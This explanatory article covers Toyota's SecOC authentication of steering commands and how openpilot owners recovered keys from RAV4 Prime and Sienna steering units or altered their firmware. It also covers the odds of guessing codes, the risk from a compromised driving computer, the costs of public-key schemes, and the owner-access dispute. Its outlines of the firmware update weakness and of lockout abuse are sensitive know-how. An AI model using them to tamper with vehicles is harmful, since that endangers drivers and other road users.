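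Those owners want to use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that runs on a separate computer made by comma.ai. According to comma.ai's *Supported Cars*, openpilot controls a car through its existing steering, gas and brake interfaces. It sends commands over CAN, the network that connects the control units in most cars. optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a record kept by Toyota owners, explains that a Toyota's steering commands normally come from its forward-facing camera. openpilot blocks the camera's commands and sends its own. An ordinary CAN message carries no proof of which device sent it, so the steering unit in an older Toyota acts on commands from either source.

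### Affected cars

In July 2026, comma.ai listed 332 supported cars and 11 models that openpilot did not yet support because of "a new message authentication method". Owners have got openpilot working on some of the 11 by using a key taken from the car. optskug says comma.ai leaves these cars off its supported list because it does not want to be responsible for breaking the security.

| Models without official support | What owners had reported by August 2026 |
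|---|---|
| RAV4 Prime, 2021 onwards | Works with a recovered key on 2021–2023 cars; steering works on one 2024 car with altered firmware |
| Sienna, 2021 onwards | Works with a recovered key on US-made cars up to 2026 and Chinese-made cars up to 2022; steering works on one 2026 Chinese-made car with altered firmware |
| Venza, 2021 onwards; Highlander, 2024 onwards | Owners could run code on the steering unit but did not find the key |
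| Tundra, 2022 onwards | The steering unit has a hardware security module, and nobody has recovered the key |
| Sequoia, 2023 onwards | Owners expect the same result as for the Tundra |
| US Corolla Cross, 2022 onwards; Camry, 2025 onwards; Lexus NX, 2022 onwards; bZ4X and Subaru Solterra, 2023 onwards | No working installation |

Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020) tells mechanics that certain replacement control units cannot communicate on the car's network until someone writes a security key to them. That bulletin covered three models, and the revised *ECU Security Key Writing* (2022) covered nine. But the keys have spread unevenly, since comma.ai supports the ordinary RAV4 up to the 2025 model year without a key.

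### From the camera to the steering unit

The cars use Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a scheme from AUTOSAR, a group of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for vehicle software. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) sets out several versions. In the one for CAN that follows the Japanese industry group JASPAR, a steering command would travel as follows:

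1. The camera joins a 16-bit number identifying the message, the steering command, and a 64-bit freshness counter that goes up with each message.
2. It uses a secret key to calculate a keyed checksum over all three, called a message authentication code.
3. It sends the command with only the last 4 bits of the counter and the first 28 bits of the code.
4. The steering unit works out the full counter from its own synchronized copy and the 4 bits it received. It then repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
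5. If the first 28 bits match, it accepts the command. If they do not, it may try the next possible counter values, up to a fixed number of attempts, before it discards the message.

In symbols, with | meaning that one piece of data follows another:

code = first 28 bits of MAC(key, identifier | command | counter)

The code is short because a classic CAN message holds only 64 bits of data. The code and the transmitted part of the counter take up 32 of them, leaving 32 for the command. The full counter still prevents replay, even though most of it is never sent.

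AUTOSAR also defines an optional setting that makes a receiver accept messages that have failed authentication. A carmaker might want this during development, but leaving it on in a finished car removes the gate.

### The odds of guessing a code

AUTOSAR's other two standard versions shorten the code to 24 bits, so one random guess has a 1 in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) chance of succeeding. With 28 bits, the chance is 1 in 268,435,456. Toyota may well use the 28-bit version, since it comes from Japanese industry, but AUTOSAR does not record which carmakers use which version.

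An attacker on the car's network can keep guessing, so the risk also depends on how many messages the steering unit will check. The table gives the average time to the first successful guess. A common type of CAN network runs at 500,000 bits a second and can carry roughly 4,000 full-length messages a second.

| Guesses the steering unit checks | 24-bit code | 28-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 47 hours | 31 days |
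| 4,000 a second, with the network full | 70 minutes | 19 hours |
| 10 a minute, because of a lockout | 3.2 years | 51 years |

The attempts in step 5 improve the attacker's odds. If the steering unit tries four counter values for each message, each guess has four chances to match, so all these times fall to about a quarter.

The lockout in the last row is hypothetical. AUTOSAR's protocol discards a bad message and goes on to the next, but it allows separate software to monitor the results. A carmaker could use that software to set a limit on bad messages. An attacker could then send a few bad messages to trigger the lockout and switch off lane-keeping.

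A lucky guess also has little effect on steering. If the camera sends 100 commands a second, one forged command lasts about a hundredth of a second before the next genuine one replaces it. The attacker learns nothing about the key from the success and has to guess again for the next message. With a 24-bit code, the chance of two correct guesses in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁸, or about 1 in 281 trillion. A single correct guess would matter much more for a command that takes effect immediately, such as unlocking a door or releasing a dose of disinfectant.

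AUTOSAR cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that codes of 64 bits or more generally give enough protection against guessing. AUTOSAR leaves shorter codes to a security expert's judgement. A 28-bit code seems defensible for a stream of steering commands but would be a poor choice for the dosing pump.

### A compromised driving computer

Compromising the computer that runs openpilot does not by itself defeat the gate if nobody has extracted the car's key. An attacker with full control of the computer's operating system can send any steering command but cannot calculate its authentication code, and the computer's memory contains no key to steal. A separate chip, which also drives the steering motor, checks the code.

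The attacker can still block commands, because openpilot's hardware sits between the camera and the steering unit. The driver then loses lane-keeping but can steer by hand, so failing closed is much easier to accept than in a car with no driver.

Toyota's own camera, by contrast, needs the key to authenticate its commands. An attacker who took over the camera could sign any steering command, and the steering unit would accept it, just as Bybit's smart contract accepted genuine signatures on the wrong transaction.

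An attacker can also use any other unit that holds the same key, even one that has no reason to steer the car. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes this as a masquerade attack. When several units share a key, a valid code shows only that one of them produced the message, so any of them can impersonate another. The genuine sender may detect a message it did not send and broadcast a warning, but this remedy creates a new way to block commands, because an attacker could send false warnings to disrupt the car.

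openpilot needs the key to sign its commands, so owners have to install the recovered key on the computer that runs openpilot. An attacker who takes over that computer can then steer the car.

### The key in the RAV4 Prime

Willem Melching, an independent security researcher, and Greg Hogan recovered the key from the steering unit of a 2021 RAV4 Prime. According to their slides for *My Car, My Keys*, Hogan is head of infrastructure at comma.ai, which has an interest in opening these cars to openpilot. They published their software and other owners have since used it, so the finding does not depend on their word alone.

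Melching and Hogan (2024) explain in *My car, My keys* that the steering unit did its cryptography in ordinary firmware. It did not use a hardware security module to hold the key, so the key was in storage that the unit's main processor could read. Anyone who could run code on that processor could copy the key.

To get that far, the researchers first used a physical attack on a steering unit's chip to read its firmware. Each car has a different key, so repeating this for every car would have been impractical. But in the firmware they found a weakness in how the unit accepted software updates, which they could exploit through the car's internal network without removing any parts.

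The update weakness also came from a shared secret, because the unit checked updates with a message authentication code. If the unit had verified a public-key signature instead, reading its firmware would not have revealed how to make an update it would accept.

This finding weakens the protection against a compromised driving computer, because the gate depends on the steering unit's update software as much as on its cryptography. The later stage of the attack needed access to the car's internal network, which openpilot's computer has. An attacker who controlled that computer could in principle have extracted the key and then steered the car.

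Melching and Hogan did find that one part of the key handling worked. When a mechanic writes the key to a replacement part, someone recording the network traffic cannot recover the key.

Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) suggested that the approach might work on much newer cars. The researchers could also run code on the steering unit of a 2023 Corolla Cross, but had not yet tried to defeat its authentication. According to optskug's later record, owners can read memory on that model but have not found the key in it.

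### Hardware security modules and altered firmware

Some newer steering units keep the key in a hardware security module that never releases it, which blocks the method that worked on the RAV4 Prime. The module was probably not a response to Melching and Hogan's talk, because optskug records one in the steering unit of a 2022 Tundra, two years before the talk.

Toyota has not fixed this weakness in all its models. Owners report recovering keys from US-made Siennas built in June 2026, more than two years after the research became public. Those cars have newer update software than the RAV4 Prime, and the original technique needed changes to work on them, but the key was still in readable storage.

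In August 2026, a pseudonymous developer published another way past the check, one that does not require extracting the key. The developer altered the steering unit's firmware so that it no longer rejects commands without a valid code. openpilot then steered a 2026 Chinese-made Sienna, and another owner reported the same result on a 2024 RAV4 Prime. Both results come from experiments on individual cars. According to optskug, failed attempts on other steering units have left some that their owners could not restore and may have to replace.

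A hardware security module alone cannot prevent this. It can report that a code is wrong, but the unit's main program still controls how the unit responds. StackWarp exploited the same separation when it made a login server treat a failed check as a success. To protect that response, the steering unit would also have to verify its main program before running it and refuse updates without a valid public-key signature.

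### Public-key signatures and their cost

If the camera signed its commands with a private key, an attacker who broke into the steering unit would find nothing there to forge them with. The attacker could still target the camera, or alter the steering unit's firmware to remove the signature check.

AUTOSAR allows signatures, but a receiver needs the whole signature to verify it, so the sender cannot shorten it to 28 bits. A typical modern signature is 64 bytes and would fill eight classic CAN messages. At 100 steering commands a second, the signatures would add 800 messages a second, or about a fifth of what the network can carry. CAN FD, a newer version of the network, allows 64 bytes in a message, but the signature would use all of them and leave no room for the command.

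A small automotive chip can also need several milliseconds to verify a signature, while a message authentication code over a few bytes usually takes microseconds. At 100 commands a second, the steering unit has 10 milliseconds for each. *Security in Automotive Networks* (2017) surveys several in-vehicle schemes and finds that they use shared keys to meet real-time requirements.

That survey also describes TESLA, a compromise that gets some of the benefit of signatures from faster calculations. The sender authenticates each message with a key that it reveals only later. By then, receivers no longer accept new messages authenticated with that key, so they cannot use it to impersonate the sender. The drawback for steering is the delay, since the unit has to wait for the key before it can trust the command.

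Giving each pair of units its own key would be simpler. A key stolen from an unrelated unit would then be useless for steering. But a thief could still forge the camera's commands with the steering unit's copy of the key, so separate keys would not have stopped the attack on the RAV4 Prime.

Every command to the dosing pump can be signed, because the pump receives few commands and a delay of several milliseconds does not affect the water.

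### The dispute over who controls the key

Melching and Hogan object that SecOC stops owners from installing devices the manufacturer has not approved. *Urge Toyota to Support OpenPilot Integration*, a petition by a RAV4 owner, asks Toyota to give each customer the key to their own car. The petitioner says that without cryptographic access, openpilot cannot fully control acceleration and braking, including in stop-and-go traffic. optskug reports similar restrictions at Ford and General Motors, so switching brands may not help for long.

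AUTOSAR justifies the scheme on safety grounds. The car may behave dangerously if a control unit can't confirm that a message has the correct value and came from the right sender. Theft is another concern. Vulners' *Rav4 firmware* describes a flaw in 2021 RAV4s that let thieves with access to the internal wiring send a forged message indicating that the car had recognised its key. Toyota UK says its newer models have enhanced security systems meant to deter this kind of attack.

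optskug claims that Toyota introduced authentication to block openpilot and other modifications, but offers no evidence of that motive. The thefts and the industry-wide standard are sufficient explanations. Blocking openpilot is still a real cost to the people who bought the cars, whatever Toyota intended.

The theft argument justifies authenticating the messages that unlock and start a car, but it is a weaker reason to withhold control of the steering from the owner. Because each car has its own key, giving an owner the key to their car would not expose anyone else's.

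The safety argument is harder to answer. A key that an owner can obtain may also reach a previous owner, a dishonest repair shop or malware on the driving computer. If the same key covers several functions, any device given the key to steer could control the others too. Badly written steering software also puts other road users at risk, and they have no say in the owner's choice.

Toyota could avoid sharing its own key by letting an owner register a second one for a chosen device. A new owner could delete that key after buying the car. The steering unit could accept commands authenticated with the second key only within fixed limits on force and rate of turn, which would also apply to an attacker who took over the device. Toyota would have to decide what limits are safe with software it has not tested, and it might face claims after a crash.
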